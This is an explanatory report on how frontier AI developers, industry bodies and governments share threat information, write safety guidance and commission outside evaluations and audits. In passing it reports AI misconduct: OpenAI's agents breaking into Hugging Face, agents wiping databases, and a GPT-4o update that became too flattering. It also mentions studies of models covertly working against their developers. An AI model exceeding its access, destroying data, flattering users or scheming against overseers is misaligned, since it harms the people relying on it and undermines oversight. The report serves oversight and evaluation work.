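United's 1974 warning stayed inside one company, and the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is meant to prevent the same thing in AI. All six members had signed it by 28 March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope, because competitors who exchange information about their products risk breaking antitrust law and giving away trade secrets. During that time it ran trial briefings, notifying researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. That material was already public, so the agreement is useful only if members also share what they wouldn't publish.

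It covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or compromise how it works. They include jailbreaks and "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attack, how they got in and what technical traces they left.
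- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Only the member firms can receive the information, and they can use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Suppose one developer finds a prompt that gets its model to give laboratory instructions for a dangerous virus. The developer can send the prompt to the other five firms, which can test their own models with it and train them to refuse. They can't use it to make their models better at biology. The agreement doesn't cover ordinary failures such as biased lending decisions or fake shops, which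 go into the public databases if anyone records them.

The third category is probably the hardest to share. A developer that tells its rivals an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks by itself also reveals how capable the model is. Sharing a jailbreak reveals much less, and a rival's model may well have the same weakness.

In February 2026 the Forum said that members had exchanged information under the agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. None of these is clearly a capability of concern, though the Forum says in general terms that members shared the information the agreement covers. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which either a legitimate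 researcher or an attacker might write. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

Outsiders can't verify any of this because the Forum didn't say how many exchanges took place or which firms contributed, and didn't name any safeguard that changed as a result. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the 2025 announcement and concluded that "details on implementation and use are unclear". Its assessors also found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

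Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish how many warnings members sent in a year, how long a typical warning took to arrive and how many led to a fix. Researchers could also run a rough test by trying a new jailbreak on the other members' models on the day one member publicly describes it. If it fails on all of them, that would be decent evidence that members share warnings.

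A company may tell its rivals about an agent breakout months before it tells the public, so the late disclosures don't settle the question. But a warning shared only through the Forum would not have reached Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, because the company wasn't among the participating firms that the Forum listed in May.

The Forum plans to share information beyond its members. Its February update set out plans for a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and for channels to governments where needed. In May it was still working on both. Each new recipient makes a leak more likely, but a developer left out may keep a weakness that the members have already fixed. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with the industry, which makes xAI an obvious candidate. Companies that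 release open-weight models are harder to include because they can use a warning only to improve their next model.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that companies and officials often use interchangeably. The distinction is useful even if one disagrees with the Forum's recommendations. The last row of the table applies it to biological risk.

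| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, before any harm | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society | Usually a company, which notifies a public authority | The developer's own teams, with outside help if necessary |
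| What it is for | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the harm and recovering |
| Biological example | A developer warns others about a prompt that defeats refusals on pathogens | The developer tells the authority that someone used its model in an attempted attack | The developer closes the account, blocks the prompt and keeps the logs |

A company can do any one of these without the others. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering, without an order from any authority. A government that receives hundreds of incident reports may have nobody qualified to act on them, and the Forum is right to warn that requiring reports doesn't create the capacity to respond.

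The Forum also argues that sharing information shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report. If a company's lawyers think that telling a rival about a flaw will oblige it to report to a regulator, they will advise it to keep quiet. Aviation supports this argument, since pilots got a confidential reporting channel separate from enforcement. The Forum asks for deadlines that leave time for proper analysis. A regulator can allow that time and still get prompt reports by asking for the basic facts within days and the causes later, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does.

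Its advice on near misses is more open to question. The Forum says that most of them are better suited to voluntary channels than to formal reports, and that companies with a duty to report should help define what they must report. A narrow definition would spare regulators many trivial reports, but it would also benefit the Forum's members, who would have less to disclose. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which publishes the reports without names so that researchers, manufacturers and other airlines can learn from them. Under the Forum's current arrangement, a near miss at one developer is shared with five competitors at most, and the public learns nothing. The Forum could have an independent body remove the sensitive details and publish the rest, as happens in aviation.

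### The Coalition for Secure AI and the American centre

Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others also co-operate on AI security through the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry consortium they launched in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards body. It publishes guidance and open-source tools for anyone who builds or uses AI systems. Its working groups have covered how to check that a model file hasn't been tampered with, how security teams should prepare for attacks on AI systems, and how to design agents safely. In 2025 it also published a framework for responding to AI incidents. Outsiders can read and criticise this work, which they can't do with the Forum's exchanges, but it doesn't warn companies about specific attacks in progress.

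President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). ISACs already collect and pass on threat information for industries such as water, finance and health care, and Cybersecurity Dive notes that this would be the first dedicated to a technology instead of a sector. AI companies could use it to warn one another and the government, and federal agencies could then alert hospitals or power companies to a new kind of attack.

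Progress was slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said that there was no timeline and that agencies were still passing a draft memo between them. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that officials were also trying not to duplicate what the private sector already had. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's existing centre, IT-ISAC, had argued for using the current network. A private group in Florida, which is not the federal centre, had already launched under the name AI-ISAC, as EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced.

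On 14 July 2026 the administration launched Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) describes as a clearinghouse where government and industry engineers receive, check and prioritise software vulnerabilities. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it, and the announcement doesn't mention the planned centre. According to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, AI companies, utilities and banks were to use it to avoid scanning for and fixing the same flaws twice, but the White House wouldn't name the companies taking part.

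Gold Eagle deals with a different problem from the Forum's agreement. A Gold Eagle vulnerability is typically a bug that an AI system has found in ordinary software, such as the software on a bank's server, whereas in the Forum's agreement it is a flaw in the AI model itself. Gold Eagle also doesn't receive incident reports. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that an organisation under active attack should still use the existing channels. Gold Eagle could help a hospital patch its computers before an AI-assisted hacker arrives, but it isn't designed for sharing warnings that a chatbot has started giving useful advice on viruses.

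The planned centre would come closer to that, and in November officials were still discussing how AI developers should share information. They may have made such sharing harder. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that without the agency, the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

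A stable law would make all these arrangements easier. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies liability and antitrust protection when they share information about cyber threats with one another or with the government. It expired in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. As of November 2026, it was due to expire again in December. Even when in force, the act covers only cyber threats, so it probably wouldn't protect a developer that warned a rival about a model's knowledge of pathogens. If it lapses, participants in Gold Eagle may have to rely on contracts for protection, as the Forum's members already do for much of what they share.

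## How best practice gets written

A developer that warns its rivals about a jailbreak helps them fix one flaw, but changing how companies test and release models in general requires guidance that they will accept. Drafters usually survey what companies already do, write up the practices they share, ask for comments, revise the text and publish it. Demanding ideas can disappear at each step. A survey misses anything that no company does yet, and if every participant has to agree, any one of them can have a sentence removed.

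### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

Frontier safety frameworks began as separate company documents. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in late 2023, and other developers followed after the Seoul summit. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum started a series of technical reports on implementing these frameworks, based mainly on its six members' practices.

The Forum also draws on academics and officials. It publishes its findings "following careful review", according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* adds that experts check cyber papers for details that could help attackers. The public first sees the finished report, which typically ends with an email address for feedback. Outsiders can't compare a draft with the final text to see what a member objected to.

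The first report in the series, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), covers three ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare it with an older model the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it probably adds no biological risk. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers check whether the model supplies "bottleneck" skills, those whose absence experts think stops most people from causing severe harm. The method that takes the most resources is to simulate much of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it. The Forum advises companies to keep testers separate from the team that builds the model.

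Companies also have to decide which risks deserve this treatment. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four criteria its members look for: the model adds risk beyond existing tools, the harm would be very large, there is a credible path to it, and it would arrive too quickly to stop or be impossible to undo. Weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerously autonomous systems, which most frameworks already cover, meet these criteria. Discrimination by hiring software would probably fail the last one because it builds up gradually, even if it affects many people.

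The third report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), describes five kinds of safeguard. Developers can limit what a model knows, train it to refuse harmful requests, detect and block misuse, restrict who has access, or help others defend themselves. The Forum acknowledges that filtering pathogen research out of the training data would also make a model worse at vaccine work, and that a small amount of further training may restore knowledge a developer has tried to remove. It therefore recommends using several safeguards together.

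*Third-Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes three jobs that outside assessors can do: checking the company's tests, running different ones, and supplying expertise the company lacks. The Forum recommends these only "where appropriate". The developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look.

The fifth report, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), applies the approach to a single domain and sets out two thresholds on which members broadly agree. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can conduct a whole attack without human help. The report also lists nine cyber benchmarks that members have cited in their publications. Seven of the nine appear in only one company's documents. The list isn't complete,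 but it suggests that two companies with the same threshold would often use different tests for it. Even on the same test, their results may not be comparable, because companies give their models different tools and prompts.

None of the five reports obliges members to do anything. The Forum describes its account of outside assessment as current practice "rather than prescribed standards", calls its list of cyber safeguards "not prescriptive", and says that other approaches to mitigation may be "equally valid". Some of this caution is justified, because models quickly become too capable for existing tests, and a rule that required a particular benchmark could soon be useless. But drafters can require that someone outside the company test its models without specifying which test to use.

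### A biological threshold from start to finish

The Forum's most developed example concerns biological threats. In Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the members agree that a model needs closer attention if it can give people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other resources in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat. Anthropic's threshold at the time was the most specific, and assumed an attacker with a basic science or engineering background, enough money and up to a year, but no specialist training.

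If a new model beats all its predecessors on biology benchmarks, comparing it with an older model can't show that it is safe, so testers next check whether it could help someone overcome the bottlenecks in carrying out a biological threat. The Forum lists five abilities to look for: producing or judging ideas for a threat, helping to get materials and equipment, helping with design (for example, by fixing problems in laboratory protocols), helping with release, and doing biological research autonomously. If the model does well on these, the company can run a trial with novices.

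The results may conflict. OpenAI's o3 matched leading virologists on a written test, but models from the same year gave novices no detectable help in Active Site's trial. The Forum advises companies to weigh several kinds of evidence but says nobody yet knows which combination shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Companies could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a model had crossed it, depending on whether they gave more weight to o3's score or to the trial.

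If the company decides that its model has crossed the threshold, it should assess the risk further or add safeguards. The brief doesn't name any safeguards, but the company could choose from the Forum's general list. For example, it could train the model to refuse questions about enhancing pathogens, run a second model that blocks dangerous answers, and give verified researchers wider access. It then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's test, for instance, was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

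| Step | What the six members broadly share | What each company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Help for people with limited scientific expertise | How much help is "significant" and who counts as a novice |
| Comparison | The model against other resources | Which resources: tools from 2021 for OpenAI, online resources from 2023 for Anthropic, what is publicly available now for Amazon and Meta |
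| Evidence | Several tests, because one is unlikely to be enough | Which tests to run and how to weigh conflicting results |
| Safeguard | Further assessment or stronger protection | Which safeguards to use and how hard they must be to defeat |
| Release | The remaining risk must be acceptable | What is acceptable, and whether a rival's conduct changes it |

The choice of comparison can decide whether a model crosses a risk threshold. In an invented example, a novice has a 2% chance of success with the resources of 2023, each new generation of models adds two percentage points, and a company treats an increase of more than five points as significant. Against the fixed 2023 baseline, the third generation crosses the threshold by raising the chance to 8%. A company that compares each model with the previous generation never sees an increase above two points, so the fifth generation can reach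 12% without crossing the threshold. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It also warns that a fixed baseline could lead a company to restrict a model that adds little to what everyone can already get elsewhere.

Some companies also let their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. According to the Forum's June 2025 survey, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It had to confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards sooner, when a rival was on track to pass a threshold without equivalent measures, though it also promised to stay more cautious than that rival and to push for regulation. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others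 adopted similar ones.

The argument for these clauses is the collective action problem that Anthropic describes, since an attacker can use whichever model is easiest to misuse. But this argument doesn't apply to the first company to reach a dangerous capability, because no competitor has a less protected model with the same capability. The clauses also let the least careful developer affect what the others do. The Forum suggests that all developers could commit to matching the current industry standard and share enough information to check that others are doing so. That might stop members from undercutting one another, but a developer outside the agreement could still lower the standard they had promised to match.

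### What agreement leaves out

Consensus weakens the Forum's texts in two ways. Its shared thresholds include only what all members accept. Microsoft and OpenAI had thresholds for models that help trained experts create new biological threats, and Anthropic had one for models that help state weapons programmes. The Forum found full consensus only on low-skilled attackers, so the shared threshold covers only them. For safeguards, the Forum instead lists the techniques members use or are researching, without requiring companies to use any of them.

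A gap can also remain for months. In May 2025 the Forum wrote that it might be useful to agree on what "significant" help means, and its cyber report nine months later repeated the sentence word for word.

Asking people outside the companies what they would include is one way to see what is missing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on whether 27 measures, narrowed from 37 after a workshop, would reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 98% thought them technically feasible. Between 51% and 78% supported limits set by a third party that would immediately stop development or release. The Forum's members set their own thresholds and treat outside assessment as optional. In these experts' view, feasibility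 doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

The survey has its own bias. Only 7.9% of the experts, about six people, came from industry, and respondents had to assume that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it. A developer could fairly object that the experts rated an ideal version of an audit. Still, the Forum consults mostly companies and gets options, while Uuk and colleagues surveyed mostly academics and non-profits and found support for obligations, so the results depend heavily on who is consulted.

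### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union brought both groups together. The AI Act requires guidance for providers of general-purpose AI, and a code of practice was due by May 2025. Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice* reports that Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission told a panel that more than a thousand stakeholders took part in writing the code.

The Commission's AI Office opened the process in September 2024 and divided the participants into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards and company governance. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio led the work on technical safeguards. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each one. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, about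 ten weeks late, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models.

The drafts were public, so anyone can trace how a proposal changed. The first draft would have required providers of the most capable models to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. By the third draft, it had moved to a list of additional risks for them to consider. The final text specifies four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of these closely match the Forum's domains. The Act didn't require this choice, since its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

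The Code kept other demanding requirements. Providers must have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. These exceptions are much narrower than "where appropriate". Providers must also define their risk levels in measurable terms, though they choose the levels themselves.

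By August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties, which apply whether or not it signs. Meta also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, where it supported a consensus that left the details to each member. Its refusal to sign is some evidence that the Code is more demanding than that consensus, although Meta's objections weren't confined to safety.

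Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the drafting of the Code. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most civil society participants had to submit questions through an online tool during large meetings. The Commission had announced the provider workshops at the start, saying that providers would be the ones applying the Code. All participants could comment in writing on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change.

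The complaint about access is fair, because speaking to a drafter face to face is worth more than submitting one comment among hundreds. It is harder to show that access shaped the result. What happened to discrimination fits that claim, but the outside evaluations and Meta's refusal don't fit it well. Critics can at least point to changes between drafts, whereas nobody outside the Frontier Model Forum can say what its members cut.

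The EU's Code took just over nine months to write. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told the panel Acosta described that formal standards for frontier AI need the rigour of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) "in a much shorter timeline". The Code's drafters came reasonably close to that speed with a thousand participants, which weakens the claim that only a small group of companies can write detailed guidance quickly.

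### Partnership on AI's guidance

Partnership on AI published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023, before most developers had a framework. Foundation models are large models that other products build on. Companies, civil society groups and academics worked on the text before Partnership on AI opened it to public comment. Its advice depends on how capable a model is and how the developer plans to release it. For the most capable models, it advises developers to start with staged release or restricted access before they consider making the weights public.

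Uuk and colleagues cite the guidance as a source for two of the three measures that stood out in their survey, risk assessments and independent audits before release. A mixed body had therefore recommended audits almost two years before the Forum's report on third-party assessments. Partners can ignore the recommendation, though, so getting them to follow it is harder than writing it.

Partnership on AI has since turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by using software. Its *AI Agents* page lists three papers from September 2025, on detecting failures as they happen, international legal tools, and preparing for agent governance. Agents also come first in its *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*, which notes that agents wiped entire databases twice in 2025. The document recommends basing oversight on the stakes, whether an action can be reversed, and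 what the agent has the power to do. By that standard, an agent that can delete a company's records needs much more supervision than one that drafts emails.

The steering committee behind these priorities had 20 members, including people from the OECD, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the BBC and Mastercard. Only two, from Google and Microsoft, worked for companies in the Frontier Model Forum. The priorities reflect this breadth and include workers, the news media and national control over AI. The breadth also makes the advice vague, because people from such different organisations can agree that a question matters much more easily than they can agree on an answer. For instance, the committee wants a deeper understanding of liability for agents but doesn't propose who should pay when an agent destroys a database.

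### How outside reviewers rate the frameworks

METR counted the common elements of 12 companies' frameworks by checking whether each one included items such as a capability threshold or a condition for halting development. This shows what a framework is missing, but it treats a vague threshold the same as a precise one.

In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the quality of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, set capability thresholds for pausing development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

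SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practices already present in the 12 frameworks. Guidance written by surveying the industry would therefore get only about halfway to SaferAI's standard, even if drafters took the best of what every company does, and the Forum often settles for what all its members have in common.

The Forum says its members' risk estimates are mostly qualitative partly because AI developers have almost none of the data on component failures that industries such as nuclear power have collected over decades. This is a good reason for companies not to have to prove that a risk is below some figure, but a much weaker reason for them not to choose the figure. Even before a company knows how to measure its annual chance of contributing to an epidemic, it can state that it won't accept a chance above one in a million. That would at least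 let others argue about whether the number is too high.

Two other reviews support the idea that companies could learn from one another. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison whose contributors include people from the Standards Council of Canada and MLCommons, finds that the frameworks offer concrete mechanisms, such as thresholds and triggers for testing, and explores how the frameworks and international risk-management standards could strengthen each other. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind documented their chemical and biological tests for three models released in spring 2025. Each company included useful details that the other two left out. But companies don't necessarily copy the better examples. Udbhav Tiwari of Signal, the messaging service, told the panel that Acosta described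 that model documentation had become less detailed over the previous several years.

Reviews also go out of date when companies rewrite their rules. The Forum said in its February 2026 cyber report that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and it listed Anthropic's threshold as of January. Anthropic had dropped the category by the end of February.

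## Turning best practice into tests and audits

A company that writes its own safety rules also decides whether it has kept them, unless an outsider checks. Outsiders can use benchmarks, third-party evaluations, audits or certificates. A benchmark lets people compare many systems cheaply, but only on a fixed set of tasks. In a third-party evaluation, people who don't work for the developer test a particular model and interpret the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A certificate is a formal statement, normally valid for a limited period, that an organisation or product met a written standard when an assessor examined it.

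Different checks reveal different things about a model that may be able to give dangerous information about viruses. Anyone can use a benchmark to count how often it answers dangerous questions. An outside evaluator can try to get round its refusals and judge whether the answers would help a novice. An auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests its framework requires, and whether a manager overruled the people who ran them. A hospital that buys the model can learn from a certificate that the company has a procedure for such risks, but not whether the procedure worked on this model.

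### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

MLCommons released version 1.0 of AILuminate, its test for hazardous chatbot answers, in December 2024. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on its method, covers 12 categories of hazard in three groups:

- Physical hazards are violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons, which include biological ones.
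- Non-physical hazards are non-violent crime, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy and breaches of intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, which are harmful only in some settings.

MLCommons prepared two sets of about 12,000 prompts each. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other hidden and uses it for official grades, so a developer can't train its model to refuse the exact test questions. Software sends each prompt to the chatbot, and a group of evaluator models judges whether the answer breaks AILuminate's written standard. MLCommons built this group by combining and fine-tuning existing open safety models. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that testers can run the benchmark on a bare model or on a complete system with its filters. Having people read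 12,000 answers for every system would be too expensive, but the evaluators' small errors matter a lot when real failures are rare.

The chatbot is graded against a reference that MLCommons builds from the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that do best on the test. If the reference fails on 1.0% of prompts, the limits are as follows.

| Grade | Rule | Failure rate in this example |
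|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 3.0% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | Above 1.5%, up to 3.0% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | Below 0.5% |
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference does | Below 0.1% |

Chatbot A fails on 0.4% of prompts and gets Very Good. Chatbot B fails on 2.0% and gets Fair.

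B's grade is fairly safe, but A's is not. On 12,000 prompts, A gives 48 bad answers, and the limit for Very Good is 60. If the true long-run rates are 0.4% for A and 1.0% for the reference, and failures are independent, a fresh set of prompts would lower A's grade to Good roughly one time in ten. Errors by the judge could also lower it. If the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless answers from every system, A's measured rate becomes 0.7% and the reference's becomes 1.3%, so A is above half the reference rate and drops to Good.

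The reference can also change. If MLCommons rebuilt it from newer small models that fail on 0.7% of prompts, A's grade would fall to "Good" even though A hadn't changed. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports MLCommons' caveat that the grade is relative and doesn't measure absolute safety. "Good" is a modest achievement for a frontier developer, because it means about as safe as the best small models that anyone can download.

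The overall grade also doesn't show which hazards the failures involve. If MLCommons spread the hidden prompts evenly, each hazard category would have 1,000. All 48 of A's failures could then be about weapons, a failure rate of 4.8% in that category. If the reference also failed on 1.0% of those prompts, A would get Very Good overall but Poor on weapons. MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard, but it lets a company advertise the overall grade alone if the company names the language, the version, the system and the date it looked up the result.

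AILuminate grades models on how often they give bad answers, which doesn't measure how much harm those answers could do. A small model that knows little virology and a frontier model that matches expert virologists can fail on the same share of prompts and get the same grade, although the frontier model's failures are far more dangerous. AILuminate therefore can't replace the capability tests in companies' safety frameworks. At launch it also tested only single exchanges in English, and it excluded hazards that take a longer conversation to appear, such as bias. MLCommons has since added French.

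People with bad intentions will try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. In October 2025 MLCommons released version 0.5 of an early jailbreak benchmark, which compares how often a system fails on plain hazardous prompts with how often it fails when testers apply known attack techniques. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap. Buyers need to know both the gap and the failure rate on plain prompts, because a system that already fails often on those may have little room to get worse.

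MLCommons has also begun work on a reliability standard for agents. This is much harder, because an agent can delete the wrong database without writing anything a judge model would flag. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

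### Time, access and the right to publish

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model sets the terms of the testing. Brundage and colleagues write that it usually sets them in individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that these contracts let it influence when the tests happen, what they cover and what the evaluators publish.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. SecureBio, the non-profit that built the virology test, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to NPR, SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often have 10 to 14 days' notice. That is too little time for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

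The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, created a standard called AEF-1. Its first version, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates to December 2025, lists minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Because SecureBio had adopted the standard, readers could see that the Astra evaluation lasted a fifth as long as AEF-1 suggests, though the standard didn't get SecureBio more time. Adoption is voluntary, and a developer can pick an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

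Labs and evaluators also disagree about what evaluators may publish. A contract seen by Reuters lets a lab bar its evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* also reports, citing unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions. It reserved a right to approve reports from firms new to it. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and doesn't ask to approve whole reports.

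The companies' worry is legitimate, because evaluators work for several labs and details of how one lab trains its models would be valuable to another. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, listed five redactions, and judged that publishing any of the redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without improving the public's understanding much.

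Evaluators with privileged access can still publish unwelcome findings. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risk from automated AI research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic continued to work with METR, which reviewed the company's next risk report in October and November, according to METR's list of publications.

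The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is less reassuring. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They said that editing had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also disclosed that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. No contract clause would have prevented this, because the evaluators were protecting their chance of future access.

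### Evaluators inside the building

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that most earlier evaluators lacked access to developers' live internal systems, so they struggled to judge whether the safeguards there were adequate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and a test of its public products would have missed them. Nuclear regulators have long sent inspectors on site for similar reasons.

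Anthropic began with Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and then opened its offices to six METR employees on 15 October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or exchanges with lawyers, and they see details of model architecture only when Anthropic approves. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

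OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, has a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR is examining bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce, a research non-profit, has six weeks to assess the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mostly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, but it can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

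In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these partners but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, can talk to only some of the staff, and are not checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The criticism is hard to answer because checking compliance with those rules is the purpose of an audit. Transluce should have broader access for a follow-up in early 2027, which may bring OpenAI closer to what Altman promised.

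Employees also have to be willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them told the press they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on staff to tell them what isn't in the documents will probably hear less after dismissals like these.

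### From evaluation to audit

Even an excellent evaluation of one model can mislead people about the company. Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor may examine the flagship model while the company runs a riskier version internally, or approve a system whose owner loosens a filter the following week. They therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust the result.

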